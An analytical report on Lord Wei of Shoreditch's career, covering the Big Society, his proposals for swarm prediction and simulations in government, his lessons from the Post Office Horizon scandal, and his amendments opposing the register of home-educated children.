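# Lord Wei on AI, work, education and civil society in the House of Lords

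## Lord Wei's background in social enterprise and the Big Society

Nat Wei, Lord Wei of Shoreditch, is a Conservative member of the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber of the UK Parliament. He has sat there since 2010 as a life peer, which means his children will not inherit his title. Before that he was a social entrepreneur, someone who founds organisations mainly to solve social problems rather than to earn a profit. He also spent a year advising David Cameron's government on the Big Society, its programme to move power and public services towards communities and volunteers. He has made only a few scattered remarks about AI in Parliament, and most of his speeches in 2025 and 2026 concern home education and the data that the state collects on families. He came to those subjects with firm ideas about what governments do well and badly, most of which he set out in 2010.

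### Charities, schools and investment

Wei spent three years at the management consultancy McKinsey and moved in 2002 to Teach First, a charity that recruits able graduates to teach in schools in poor areas, according to the dates in UK Parliament's *Lord Wei*. Accounts of his role in founding the charity differ. The Cabinet Office, in *Nat Wei appointed as Big Society adviser* (2010), called Brett Wigdortz the founder and Wei one of the founding staff. Another government announcement of the same day, *Government launches Big Society programme* (2010), called Wei the founder, and he calls himself a co-founder. The Cabinet Office's version is the most specific and probably the most reliable. Wei told Brecknell (2010), in an interview for Civil Service World, that he was motivated more by a sense of adventure than by a burning conscience. He liked starting things, and became concerned about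 poverty and failing schools once he was doing the work.

After working briefly in venture capital, he joined ARK (Absolute Return for Kids), a children's foundation with hedge-fund backing. There he founded Future Leaders, which prepares potential head teachers for inner-city schools, and ran it in 2006 and 2007. In the same years he was building up the Shaftesbury Partnership, a firm that designs and advises on social projects. By the firm's own account, given in SourceWatch's *Shaftesbury Partnership*, one of its first commissions was a "rite-of-passage programme" that became the Conservative Party's policy of a National Citizen Service. The pilot was called The Challenge, and Wei co-founded the charity that ran it, The Challenge Network. So when he entered government, he was promoting, among other things, a scheme his own firm had designed.

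His later work leans towards technology and investment. Parliament lists him as an adviser to the venture capital firm Future Planet Capital from 2018, the supply-chain financial technology company Sweetbridge from 2020, and the asset manager Dot Investing from 2021. On his website's *About* page, he describes himself as a technology expert as well as a social innovator.

### What the Big Society was for

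Cameron launched the programme in Downing Street on 18 May 2010 and announced Wei's peerage at the same event. He said the aim was to "take power away from politicians and give it to people". His *Big Society Speech* (2010), given that July, set out the details. Government would encourage volunteering and giving, open public services to charities, social enterprises and private companies, and let neighbourhoods take over parks, libraries and post offices. Ministers would push decisions down from Whitehall, find capital for small organisations that could not afford to wait for payment by results, and publish far more data. If the police published where and when crimes happened, for instance, residents could hold them to account, or start a youth club at the time when trouble usually began. Cameron denied that society would "spring up" by itself once the state withdrew, and said government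 had to help build it.

Wei worked from the Office for Civil Society, a Cabinet Office unit. Civil society here means charities, social enterprises, faith groups, families and community groups acting outside the state and the market. He described the job to Brecknell as championing the Big Society across departments, helping voluntary groups become strong enough to use their new powers, and working with outside bodies to interest the public. In *Lord Wei stands down* (2011), the notice of his departure, Cameron credited him with an important role in three schemes.

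The most ambitious was National Citizen Service. Wei told Rentoul (2010), in *Meet 'Mr Big'... he's in charge of the PM's social revolution*, that 16-year-olds would spend two weeks on a residential challenge and a third week at home, then give 50 hours to a project they had designed and pitched to community leaders. The pilot had 150 places in 2009 and 500 in the summer of 2010. Wei wanted 300,000 within five years, and close to the whole age group of 650,000 within eight. He accepted that this might cost £1 billion a year and compared it to the founding of the National Health Service, which shows that he did not oppose large national programmes in principle.

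Community Organisers were to be trained to help neighbours form groups and get things done. Wei told Brecknell that they had to stay independent, so government should not fund them. Cameron, however, had promised to help find and fund one for each of the four areas that tried the Big Society first. The target was 5,000 organisers by March 2015. *Social change through local action* (2015), published in the civil service's own magazine, Civil Service Quarterly, put the number recruited at well over 6,000, but that figure does not show what the organisers achieved. The last of the three, the Big Society Bank, was to finance charities and social enterprises through intermediaries, using money from dormant bank accounts and a further £200 million from the banks.

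Wei was Big Society adviser for about a year. He had no private income and found out only at the last minute that the post was unpaid, according to Hackney Citizen's *'Big society' tsar Lord Wei leaves post after less than a year*, and he had to give up his work with other charities to avoid a conflict of interest. In February 2011 he cut his hours to earn a living. The New Statesman recalled that this drew derision, since the policy itself depended partly on unpaid work. On 25 May he resigned to help the Community Foundation Network, a charity that promotes local giving. He said that the hard work now had to happen in communities and did not mention money. Trade unions told Johnstone (2011) that the policy was collapsing. The acting head of Acevo, an association of charity leaders, wanted him to leave the Lords as well, as Civil Society's *Lord Wei quits as Big Society adviser* (2011) reported.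 The Cabinet Office said that he had finished developing the policy and needed no successor.

### Cover for cuts?

The main criticism of the Big Society was that it disguised spending cuts. Ministers were asking volunteers to do more while councils, with less money from Whitehall, cut grants to the charities that the programme relied on. Cameron replied in the *PM's speech on Big Society* (February 2011) that a stronger society was worth building whatever happened to public spending. He argued that any prime minister would have had to make cuts, so it was better to help communities run what the state could no longer afford. When a questioner from the charity sector told him that the cuts were hurting disadvantaged places, he answered that 75% of charities took no government money and that he could not dictate council budgets. That figure does not answer the objection, because the charities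 in trouble were among the other 25%.

He conceded more elsewhere, accepting that there was no single policy and that much of the activity was already going on. The point, he said, was to have more of it. That is a fair answer to the complaint that nothing was new, but it did not give officials a plan. According to UK Parliament's *Big Society doesn't do enough to help the 'little society'* (2011), the House of Commons Public Administration Select Committee complained at the end of 2011 that there was still no plan. The committee also warned that large contractors and the biggest charities would keep dominating public contracts because small groups could not cope with the bidding.

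The harshest verdict came from the think tank Civil Exchange, which audited the programme over three years. *Big Society has failed, concludes three-year study* (2015) reported that only 34% of people felt able to influence local decisions, a lower share than in any earlier year measured since 2001. The share who felt they belonged to their neighbourhood had dropped from 78% to 70% in about two years. Demand had risen at 88% of charities, and 32% felt able to meet it. The programme did have some effect, as communities had used their new legal rights more than 2,000 times. These national figures cannot separate the effects of the Big Society from those of austerity, and the programme might have done better in easier years. They do show that most people did not notice the shift of power Cameron had promised.

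### How Wei thinks social change happens

Wei had anticipated some of this. In *Social Policy Debate* (2010), his maiden speech in the Lords on 16 June, he listed risks that could make the project fail, including unclear goals, too little money, resistance from institutions, capture by vested interests, and apathy. UK Parliament's *Lords debates impact of budget on people in poverty* (2010) explains that maiden speeches are usually uncontroversial. Wei's includes courtesies, but it also contains the theory behind everything else he said that year.

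The theory is that small groups change things, and that people need social capital to join one, meaning the contacts, trust and know-how that come from other people. Wei told the House that he had gone to a comprehensive school in Milton Keynes among families with little money, and had got to university because teachers and mentors shared their social capital with him. He most valued the kind he called "bridging", which links people of different backgrounds. At university his team beat better-qualified rivals in a business competition run on a computer simulation. He said the team had no special training but had organised itself to make reasonably good decisions faster.

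He had made the same case more angrily before the election. In *How to unleash the virtue of volunteers* (2010), an article for The Independent, Wei described a young man in east London who offered his time to four charities. Two never called back, one had nothing for him, and the fourth wanted a criminal records check that would take weeks, so he gave up. A friend at another charity was afraid to speak in public in case it lost its government funding. Wei concluded that people were willing to volunteer but the system was driving them away. He proposed getting more people into groups and removing the practical barriers, which he expected to take a long time.

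None of this makes him an advocate of simply shrinking the state. His image for the Big Society in the maiden speech was a coral reef. Core public services, which protect the vulnerable, are the seabed; the charities and other organisations that deliver services are the coral; local citizens' groups are the fish. No part should dominate. Two weeks later, in the Lords speech that he published as *Local Communities* (2010), Wei put the choice as one between a "controlling state" and an "enabling state", and gave each party its duties:

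- Central government should pass powers down, publish data on what services cost and achieve, and stay on hand to protect the vulnerable. It should also put up with failure, so long as the failures are small and local.
- Councils should facilitate more and deliver less.
- Social enterprises and other bodies between the centre and the citizen should make new laws and data usable, and see that the changes are fair.
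- Citizens, in their millions, should use their new rights, help to run services and complain when they are bad, without leaving the work to a few.

In the same speech, he warned against handing over power without money, and singled out councils that cut grants to effective social enterprises because outside bodies are easier to cut than staff. He told Brecknell that if local taxpayers say how they want their money spent, and safeguards protect the poor, then democracy has worked faster than it does through ministers, and the public must share the blame when things go wrong. A neighbourhood might start with a very small sum and receive more once it had shown, perhaps online, that it could spend it well. The civil servant would become something like a "social venture capitalist", picking out the local projects that worked and helping them grow.

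Wei gave technology a modest role in this and was hopeful about it. He wanted citizens to rate services as customers rate sellers on Amazon and eBay, partly so that government would need fewer rules and inspectors. His model was William Perrin, a resident of King's Cross in London who set up a website to cope with the paperwork of volunteering. Neighbours used it to post photographs of vandalism and abandoned property and to expose public bodies that did not respond. After four years it held 900 articles. Wei discussed the web and open data but did not mention AI in either speech. He mostly wanted data about the state released for citizens to use, and did not discuss data the state held about citizens, which became his worry fifteen years later.

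The student competition, the website and Teach First are thin evidence, because they are successes Wei knew personally and we can learn little from them about places where nobody set up a website. Wei recognised this gap. He told Brecknell that much of his work concerned communities not yet able to come together and fill in a form, and called designing government for them "very challenging". His best answer was for the state to treat social capital as a result worth paying for in its own right when it commissions services.

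### What a backbench peer can do

Wei has sat since 2011 as a backbencher, a member without a government post, and readers have to piece together his views from different kinds of intervention. Speeches in debate are the best evidence, because he chooses the argument, has a few minutes to make it, and is reported in Hansard, the official, lightly edited record of what members say in Parliament. An amendment is narrower but more exact, since it proposes particular words for a bill. Many are probing amendments, which a peer tables to make the government explain its intentions and usually withdraws without a vote, so the wording may not be the law he wants. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Wei and Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay* includes a transcript of Wei arguing for amendments in this way on the proposed register of children educated outside school.

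Questions reveal less about a member's views. A member puts an oral question to a minister in the chamber, and others follow with short supplementary questions, which leave room to raise a concern but hardly to argue a case. Members use written questions mostly to get facts. In October 2025, for example, Wei used two to ask about official guidance and the date of a document. Committee questions need the most caution, because a member may put a case he does not believe to a witness in order to hear the answer, and the committee's report is made on behalf of all its members. Wei served on the Lords Science and Technology Committee from May 2022 to January 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Wei*.

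Wei's voting record is of almost no help. The same site counts 80 votes by him in the Parliament elected in 2024, and none against the majority of his party. Its tallies need care, because it lists no spoken contributions by him on legislation in that Parliament, yet he spoke on the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill on 1 May 2025.

Peers must declare relevant interests when they speak, and Wei has declared interests in technology investment and education that relate to the subjects of his later speeches. In July 2021, in the debate on the *Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) (Amendment) (Coronavirus) Regulations 2021*, he told the House that Future Planet Capital, which he advised, had a stake in the start-up behind the AstraZeneca vaccine. He declared the same advisory role in a January 2025 debate on energy storage. In a February 2024 speech on pupils' mental health,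 which he reprints in *Posts by Lord Wei of Shoreditch*, he declared that he was a parent of both home-educated and state-educated children and sat on the board of an organisation that provides private education.

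## AI in government decisions and public services

Wei set out his views on technology in government mainly in a speech in the Lords in December 2021 and two articles he published on his website in early 2024. Only the article on the Post Office's Horizon scandal discusses AI by name. The speech is about making better laws, and the other article is about simulating inequality.

### The 2021 speech on better laws

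Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021) records a short speech by Wei about how the House of Lords should run itself. He did not mention AI, and his only reference to swarms was the phrase "swarm-based feedback". Biographical accounts nonetheless cite the speech as evidence that he champions AI-assisted "swarm" prediction.

Wei spoke on 8 December 2021 in Grand Committee, where peers debate away from the main chamber and do not vote. Many of the other speakers complained about the management of the House, including the loss of the clerks' wigs and the closure of the Bishops' Bar. Wei said that the House exists to make better laws and that peers should judge its management by that. He said that many laws go unused, especially those that ministers push through by regulation, and suggested working out what Parliament spends for each law that people use. He guessed several million pounds but admitted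 that he had not done the calculation. The figure would be a poor measure on its own, because a law that everyone obeys may never reach a court.

Wei's proposals covered laws before and after they passed. While a law was in draft, peers and eventually the public would discuss it on a "legislative Wiki", built with the help of Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. They could suggest changes and predict what would work, while judges and outside experts looked for flaws. Six months or a year after the law passed, the public would test it through technology such as swarm-based feedback, to check that it was working and being used as intended. The public would also rate laws, as customers rate hotels on Tripadvisor.

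Some of these ideas were older. Lord Wei had called the Lords "a kind of human Wikipedia" in January 2015, in the debate *House of Lords* (2015), and the ratings date back to his time working on the Big Society. He also declared an interest because his firm, the Shaftesbury Partnership, was exploring some of the tools he recommended.

The reply to Wei came from the Senior Deputy Speaker, Lord Gardiner of Kimble, who chairs several of the House's internal committees, rather than from a minister. Gardiner said that he was "not very technical" but was committed to "road-testing laws", and he welcomed a proposal for a committee to review Acts after they had passed. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green peer who spoke straight after Wei, agreed that the public should be more involved. She favoured citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group hears evidence and looks for consensus.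 Neither peer mentioned swarms, though both supported Wei's aim.

### How a swarm reaches a decision

In swarm prediction, software combines the live judgements of a group into one forecast or decision. Wei did not name a product. One that researchers have tested is Swarm, from the American company Unanimous AI, which is modelled on the way honeybees choose a nest. Shah, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists*, describe how a session works:

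1. Everyone logs in at the same time and sees the same question, with the possible answers arranged around a puck.
2. Each person moves a magnet on the screen to pull the puck towards an answer. The distance between magnet and puck sets the strength of the pull.
3. A server combines all the pulls from moment to moment. It takes account of how strongly each person is pulling and whether they have changed their mind.
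4. Everyone watches the puck move and can hold out or switch to another answer. They do not know who the others are and cannot talk to them.
5. The session ends when the puck reaches an answer. If that does not happen in the time allowed, about a minute, the software records that there was no consensus.

Unlike people answering a poll, the participants react to one another before the result is settled. The AI is only the program that weighs their pulls, and the participants supply all the knowledge. Newer experiments give AI more to do. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), an AI agent joined small groups that were forecasting the results of games. The agent searched the internet and shared what it found without being asked.

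In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) tested Swarm on 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke universities. They split the radiologists into groups of seven and six and gave both groups the same 50 chest X-rays. Twenty of the 50 patients had pneumonia, judging by their later scans and treatment. For each X-ray, the radiologists first worked alone to estimate the chance of pneumonia and then answered together as a swarm. Individuals were right 76% of the time on average, a majority vote of the same people 80%, and the swarms 84%.

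The swarm therefore beat a simple vote by two X-rays in 50. Its advantage was even smaller in the accuracy of its probabilities, which had an error of 0.134, against 0.140 for the average of everyone's estimates. The radiologists had always studied the image once before the swarm judged it, and some of the authors worked for Unanimous AI. The best result came from combining the swarms with an AI model. The model alone got 82% of the X-rays right, and this rose to 91% when the swarms took over the 20 cases where its confidence was lowest.

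Other tests are also encouraging but small. Shah and colleagues gave 36 knee scans to three senior radiologists. Working as a swarm, the radiologists recognised 8 of the 15 healthy knees, compared with only 2 by majority vote. But they missed two of the 21 injured knees as a swarm and none by majority vote. The researchers said they had too few scans for a statistically significant result. In forecasting, *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that 75 sports fans working as a swarm got 70% of their picks right in a set of American college football games, compared with 50% for individuals and experts.

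These findings are weak evidence for how a swarm would work in Parliament. A patient either has pneumonia or does not, and doctors can usually find out later. Peers disagree about what a law is for, so a swarm could bring them to agreement without making them any more accurate. The radiologists had no stake in the answer, but a campaign group would have good reason to fill a public swarm with its supporters. Stubborn people might also gain influence in a system that takes account of conviction. Anonymity may have helped the radiologists resist pressure from colleagues, but legislators are supposed to answer for their decisions. Wei wanted swarms to be used for every law, but *Wisdom of the (AI) Crowd* (2026) describes large and diverse human swarms as slow and expensive to organise.

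A swarm might still be useful for narrow questions with checkable answers, such as how many councils will be using a new power in a year. Parliament should first find out whether a swarm does better than a simple average, which costs almost nothing.

### The lessons Wei drew from Horizon

In *The Fujitsu Scandal*, published on his website on 13 January, Wei (2024) treated Horizon as a warning about AI, although it was ordinary accounting software. Fujitsu built Horizon, and the Post Office used it in its branches. Bugs in the software produced false shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, for theft and fraud. Cambridge Blog's *robogovt how should we regulate automated government decision making* (2025) reports 736 wrongful prosecutions between 2000 and 2014, and at least four suicides. Meil, in *The U.K. Post Office Scandal*, puts the number falsely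 charged at more than 900.

Wei began with procurement, arguing that officials buy from large contractors because a big name looks safe, but that size can hide complexity that later leads to sudden failure. A former civil servant who had run a major department told Wei he had given up meeting start-ups, however good, because they so rarely got through the buying process. Wei contrasted this with Estonia, where small suppliers have built systems that he thought failed much less often than British ones.

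Wei was right that government relies heavily on a few suppliers. The New Statesman (2024) reported that Fujitsu had won 197 public contracts since 2012. But it also concluded that officials could have prevented the Horizon disaster by writing a proper contract or holding the company to account. That failure of supervision could happen with a supplier of any size. In FCCJ's *dark horizons*, a former Fujitsu developer said that part of Horizon had no test documents or code reviews, which start-ups can also skip. Wei's argument also suits his work as an adviser to venture capital, and he did not mention that work in the article.

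He next complained about unaccountable power. He wrote that overworked officials want laws that help them close cases faster, and that they now have more data than ever, "brimming with false positives". Post Office executives could take people to court with little supervision from Parliament or anyone else. He blamed this on public bodies being given powers to prosecute, but the Post Office needed no special power because any company in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution.

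Wei also wanted programmers to build the principles of the common law into their software. A system should presume people are innocent and give them a real way to appeal, with a human to take their side. This is a good idea, although the courts did not protect the sub-postmasters either. Judges at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The defendants could hardly find such evidence because they had no access to the system and data behind their convictions, as the legal charity Public Law Project explains in *how can government avoid the next horizon scandal*.

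The last problem was a lack of expertise. Wei used the term "digital twin" for any computer record that stands in for something real, such as a branch's accounts or a citizen's finances. Errors build up unless someone checks the record against what it represents, and nationally they can affect thousands or millions of people. He thought such errors could also affect bank customers, people whom the police have wrongly linked to a crime, and parents accused of neglect on the basis of a system's records. The last example is close to his later campaign over data on home-educated children.

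From all this he drew four conclusions for the age of AI:

- Government should make room for smaller firms to build prototypes and run long pilots, so that replacements are ready when current systems fail.
- Parliament and others should rebuild accountability, partly through prediction markets on projects and policies.
- Developers should design fairness and appeal into software from the start, instead of leaving the courts to clean up afterwards.
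- Forensic investigators should stand up for people with no means of fighting back, because AI is starting to run every system that citizens depend on.

The fourth is the strongest. Wei also wrote that "human oversight is always necessary", but the investigators, lawyers and judges in the Horizon cases trusted the computer's output. Oversight only helps if the people doing it have the skill to find a fault and a reason to look for one.

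In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if something happens. If a contract that pays £1 when a project finishes on time sells for 30p, the price implies about a 30% chance that it will. The former developer said that people inside Fujitsu knew about Horizon's problems before the launch, and a market open to them might have revealed this. But Fujitsu would presumably have banned its staff from trading, and no market price could have shown whether a particular sub-postmaster had taken the money.

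Public Law Project drew similar lessons but was more specific about the law. People cannot challenge an automated decision if they do not know that an algorithm was involved, so it called for transparency, an effective regulator and legal aid. Wei praised transparency but did not propose a duty to disclose or a regulator.

### Simulating inequality

Three weeks later, on 6 February 2024, Wei published *Decoding Pareto*, a much more optimistic article, on his website (Wei, 2024). He argued that agent-based models could help politicians get past the old quarrel over inequality. These are computer simulations in which many simple actors follow rules and an overall pattern emerges.

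In a very small example, four people, A, B, C and D, start with £100 each. In every round, each person invests everything and tosses a coin. Heads doubles their money and tails halves it. Suppose A and B throw heads in the first round, and A and C in the second. The last row shows what happens if the government also takes 20% of everyone's wealth after each round and shares it out equally.

| | A | B | C | D | A's share |
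|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £100 | £100 | £100 | £100 | 25% |
| After round 1 | £200 | £200 | £50 | £50 | 40% |
| After round 2 | £400 | £100 | £100 | £25 | 64% |
| After round 2, with the tax | £327 | £105 | £135 | £57 | 52% |

A ends up with 16 times as much as D, although they began as equals and nobody was cleverer or worked harder. This result impressed Wei, who credited it to the physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud. Wei overstated how new it was when he wrote that nobody had previously understood inequality this way. In 1996, Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell had already published Sugarscape, a simulated society in which wealth becomes unequal.

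Such a model need not involve machine learning. A programmer writes the rules and the computer follows them, and anyone could run the example above with a coin and paper. Researchers can add AI. *How Inequality shapes Fiscal Policy*, a thesis on Italy, for example, uses deep learning to model how its simulated workers choose jobs. Wei did not mention AI in the article, so it is evidence of his interest in computer modelling but not of his views on AI.

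He concluded from the models that neither faster growth nor redistribution addresses the root causes of inequality. The example partly supports him, since the tax leaves the coin tosses in place and the government has to keep collecting it. But the tax also more than doubles what D ends up with. Dubach (2025), in *Agent-based Systems for Modeling Wealth Distribution*, found that a 1% wealth tax stopped the richest agents in his simulation from holding more than three or four times their starting wealth. That is a simulation too, and it leaves out people who move their money abroad. Even so, these models are hard to use as an argument against redistribution.

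Wei's preferred remedy was to help people build wider networks through schemes such as Teach First, angel investing and royal patronage. He may be right, but this does not follow from the model he described, in which nobody has a network. He took the remedy from unnamed "recent research", and it matches what he had believed about social capital since 2010. He accepted that models will rarely give an exact answer, but hoped they would help governments compare scenarios and prepare for crises. A new consortium, 4Impact, was to offer these tools to policymakers.

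### Who would run the tools?

Wei wanted more technology in government in 2021 and February 2024, but between those dates he warned that officials trust computers too much. These positions are compatible because he had different uses in mind. The Post Office used Horizon's figures against individuals, who went to prison when the figures were wrong. Swarms, wikis and prediction markets would let outsiders check the government's own laws and projects. Wei recommended prediction markets in the Fujitsu article itself, as a remedy for unaccountable power.

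Somebody would still have to run them, though, and whoever chooses the question and invites the participants can steer a swarm. Shah and colleagues describe Swarm's algorithm as proprietary, so Parliament would depend on a supplier's private rules for deciding whose pull counts most. Wei disliked something very similar about Horizon. Simulations may be even harder to check. An auditor can compare a branch's accounts with the cash in the till, but there is no such test for a model of how a society will behave in twenty years. If a department used a simulation to decide which towns to help, the towns that lost out would need the same appeals and independent experts that Wei wanted for sub-postmasters.

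He did not apply the lessons of Horizon to his own proposals in any of these texts, although doing so would not be difficult. Parliament could try a swarm on a few laws, compare it with an ordinary survey, and refuse to buy any system whose workings outside experts could not inspect.

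## Education, families and the state's use of data

In July 2025 Wei cited Horizon again, to oppose a plan in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to make some parents get the council's consent before taking a child out of school. According to the transcripts in Parallel Parliament's *7 Lord Wei debates involving the Department for Education*, he told the Lords that such scandals came from assuming that the state knew what was going on and made no mistakes. The bill had its second reading, the debate on a bill's general principles, on 1 May 2025 and became law a year later. It also proposed a register of every child educated outside school, which Wei, who home-educates his own children, said he totally opposed. He spoke about data and official power in general, and did not mention AI or algorithms in the speech he wrote for 1 May or in those he made on 18 September, when other peers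 discussed AI at length.

### What the register would record

Parents in England must secure a suitable education for their children, at school or elsewhere, but those who teach at home have had no legal duty to tell the council. Councils have to look for children who are not getting a suitable education, and most already keep a voluntary list. The bill required every council to keep a register of children not in school, and parents to supply information for it.

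In the debate of 2 September 2025, which Westminster Brief reprints, the education minister, Baroness Smith of Malvern, explained what the register would contain. Parents would have to give the child's name, date of birth and address, and say where the child was being educated and by whom. Ministers could add items by regulation, such as past child protection inquiries and protected characteristics (which include race, religion and disability). Parents could decline to supply this extra information, but councils would have to record it if they already held it or could reasonably obtain it.

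Smith called the parents' part limited, and Wei called the data extensive. Both descriptions were reasonable, because a parent could leave a box empty and the council could fill it from its own files.

Parents would normally have 15 days to provide information. Lord Hacking, a Labour peer, thought this far too harsh, since families would have to report a new teacher at an evening class or a new preacher at Sunday school. Smith replied that small changes can matter, because an extra half hour a week might bring a child's time at one place to 18 hours, which could mean the place was an illegal school. She said that failing to supply information would not lead directly to a fine. But a council that is not satisfied with a child's education can issue a school attendance order, which obliges the parents to enrol the child at a school.

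### An overreaching state

Wei (2025) set out his objection of principle in *Regarding the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, the full version of the second reading speech he had to shorten for the chamber. He wrote that citizens have a right "not to be monitored by an overreaching state". He argued that Parliament had protected parents' choice of education in 1944 because it had seen what fascist and Stalinist governments did with schools. He warned Labour that a future hard-right government could purge progressive ideas from the curriculum and use the new powers to stop families escaping into home education.

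In September he proposed Amendment 502YR as a safeguard. It would have let the courts make the final decision on parents' rights during an emergency or a period of authoritarian rule. Smith rightly said it would not work, because any Parliament can repeal what an earlier one has passed. The warning still has some merit, because an existing list of families would save an authoritarian government time.

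Other parts of the speech are weaker. Wei suggested that the Department for Education might see home-educating families as potential extremists, and quoted a 2023 job advertisement for a division that dealt with both counter-extremism and education outside schools. But the fact that the two subjects shared a manager doesn't show that officials suspected parents. He also called the register a "honeypot" for hostile hackers and thought a leak was likely "given the rise of quantum computing". Councils would hold sensitive records about vulnerable children, but a stolen password is enough to expose those records, with or without quantum computing.

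His best argument rested on data protection law, which lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Wei told the House on 3 July that the department had accepted that names, addresses and the child's date of birth were enough to find children not in school, and had then added other items because they might be helpful. Smith answered that councils must know who is teaching a child, and where, to spot unsafe or unsuitable education. That justifies asking about tutors but not recording protected characteristics, which she defended more loosely as a way to help councils understand and support children.

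### Would it find the children most at risk?

On 3 July, Wei also argued that the register would miss the children it was meant to protect, because parents who abuse them or hide them from the authorities would not sign up. He said councils would therefore spend their time on families who were doing a good job. Lord Storey, a Liberal Democrat and former head teacher, replied that children were going missing because nobody was doing anything at present. His colleague Baroness Humphreys cited the support of the children's charity NSPCC and the Children's Commissioner. Smith accepted that home education is not a safeguarding risk in itself, but said it can let children slip out of sight.

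Wei is probably right that the worst parents will not register. But a register can still help officers narrow their search. Suppose a council's other records show 1,000 children without a school place, and the parents of 900 of them register. Officers then have 100 children to look for instead of 1,000. This only works if the other records are good.

Wei himself had proposed using those records. In June 2022, when the Conservative government's Schools Bill contained a similar register, he told the Lords that the register was mainly there "to fix an IT problem". He said government could compare birth certificates, household information and school rolls to work out which children were not in school. This was possible, but the comparison alone could not distinguish a child learning happily at home from one who had gone missing. It would also mean matching records on every family in the country,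 which is arguably more intrusive than a register. By 2025 he was objecting to councils cross-referencing families' data.

In his second reading text, Wei also wrote that child protection investigations in England rose by 200% between 2005 and 2022, while the share that ended without a protection plan rose from 55% to 70% and the rates of child deaths and serious harm did not change. He called most of the investigations false positives. But on his figures, for every 100 investigations in 2005 there were 300 in 2022, and the number leading to a plan doubled from 45 to 90, so the extra investigations did identify more children whom officials thought needed protection. The unchanged death rate is better evidence for his view, although many other things affect it.

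### The load on councils

Wei's third, practical argument was that councils would have to register more than 100,000 home-educating families, and each doubtful entry could start an inquiry. He said overstretched officers already had too many databases to search and might fail to reach the children who needed help.

He therefore moved Amendment 230, which would have excused families from registering if they met any one of three conditions:

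- An experienced home educator swore that the parent could provide a suitable education.
- The parent had paid for the child to sit at least three national qualifications.
- The child was enrolled with a recognised online school or similar provider.

Related amendments would have exempted asylum seekers and families fleeing war or disaster. Baroness Blake of Leeds, replying for the government, said none of the three conditions could assure a council that a particular child was being taught properly. She was "particularly disappointed" by the exemptions for refugees because she thought they stood to gain most from being known to the council. Wei answered that he wanted only to spare people who might not read English a two-week deadline, not to deny refugees support. Baroness Barran, for the Conservatives, and Lord Addington, a Liberal Democrat, also backed a register, and Wei withdrew the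 amendment.

The exemptions might not have saved much work, because somebody would have had to check the sworn statements and exam entries. In 2022, when Wei wanted to exempt parents who were already teaching well, the Labour peer Lord Soley made a similar point by asking how anyone could decide who qualified without giving the state even more power.

### Amendments to make councils answer to parents

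Most of Wei's other amendments tried to change how councils behave. Ministers resisted all of those below.

| Amendment | What it would have done | The minister's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 203A | Required council consent to leave school only in child protection cases, and no longer for special school pupils | Losing a special school's support is a major upheaval and needs a check. Wei withdrew it. |
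| 218 | Allowed only officers who had home-educated their own children for two years to make decisions about home education | It would exclude about 99% of the population. |
| 223 | Set up an independent ombudsman for home-educating parents | The final decision should rest with the Secretary of State. |
| 280 and 282 | Limited requests for information to one a year unless there was cause for concern | A council could miss an important change for twelve months. |
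| 502YN | Made ministers review every measure each year and let those that failed lapse | Normal reviews are enough, and repeal may not be the right remedy. |

The case for an ombudsman is stronger than the reply suggests. Wei and Lord Lucas, a fellow Conservative, said that appeals to the Secretary of State almost never succeed, and Lucas knew of one success. Smith pointed out that the bill created a new review process for consent decisions, so the record of past appeals might not apply. However, the minister responsible for the policy would still be the reviewer.

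Amendment 270, whose text appears in Parallel Parliament's *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2025), would have required each council to set up an advisory board made up mainly of home-educating parents. A council that went against the board's formal advice would have had to publish its reasons within 28 days. Lucas moved the amendment on 2 September because Wei was at a family wedding. Storey liked the idea, which one council already followed, but did not want to make it compulsory. The Earl of Effingham, for the Conservatives, thought it potentially unnecessary. The board would have given parents a role similar to the one Wei gave citizens in his Big Society proposals of 2010. It could have exposed clumsy forms and unfair letters, but it could not have represented children whom the council had never found.

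Amendment 426D, on sharing good practice, came up on 10 September. Every council would have reported each year how many home educators it had, how many complaints they made and how many school attendance orders it issued. A council with 500 home educators, 10 complaints and 5 orders, for example, would have scored 2% for complaints and 1% for orders, with lower scores being better. The government would then have paid the best tenth of councils to advise the worst tenth.

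Wei had reason to want to compare councils. According to Parallel Parliament, he told the House that one council had issued 270 notices in a year in an area with only 320 home-educated children. He also praised Salford for training its staff and Portsmouth for holding joint meetings with parents and schools. But the scores would have been easy to misread. A council that never checked on anyone would issue no orders and might get few complaints, and would then be paid to teach others. Portsmouth also shows the problem, because Wei elsewhere criticised it for serving notices or orders on more than 70% of its home-educated children. He said compiling the figures would take an hour or so, and withdrew the amendment after the minister promised him a letter.

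### The government's own use of data

Amendment 502YQ went much further than the register. It allowed the state to collect, keep or process a child's personal data only where strictly necessary to protect the child from significant harm, the test courts use before taking a child into care. The explanatory statement published by UK Parliament says the aim was to prevent excessive collection of children's data "in educational settings". Officials could gather only what the particular risk required, so a concern about neglect would not justify questions about religion. The amendment also sought to stop officials building long-term behavioural profiles of children, and gave ministers six months to publish guidance.

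Wei said on 18 September that he was mainly probing the government's intentions. He warned against creating "a database state by accident" and said that families who feel watched may avoid services that could help them. He also told the House about a mother who was followed in public after someone wrongly referred her to social services.

Smith replied to Wei that safeguarding includes preventing harm as well as responding to it. Teachers often notice the early signs, she said, and schools had made 126,000 referrals to children's social care in the previous year. Schools also need data for their other legal duties and could face legal challenges if they failed to carry them out. She asked Wei not to press the amendment.

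Her second point is enough to reject the wording, because schools keep attendance marks, exam results and parents' phone numbers, and few of these are strictly necessary to prevent significant harm. A narrower amendment, limited to the register and to a published list of permitted uses, would have been harder to refuse.

Wei and Lucas had earlier proposed deleting part of the register clause to find out why the government needed the data and how it would use it, according to a list of amendments published by UK Parliament. According to Parallel Parliament, Effingham called their questions about national use of the register valid but was cautious about a proposed transparency register.

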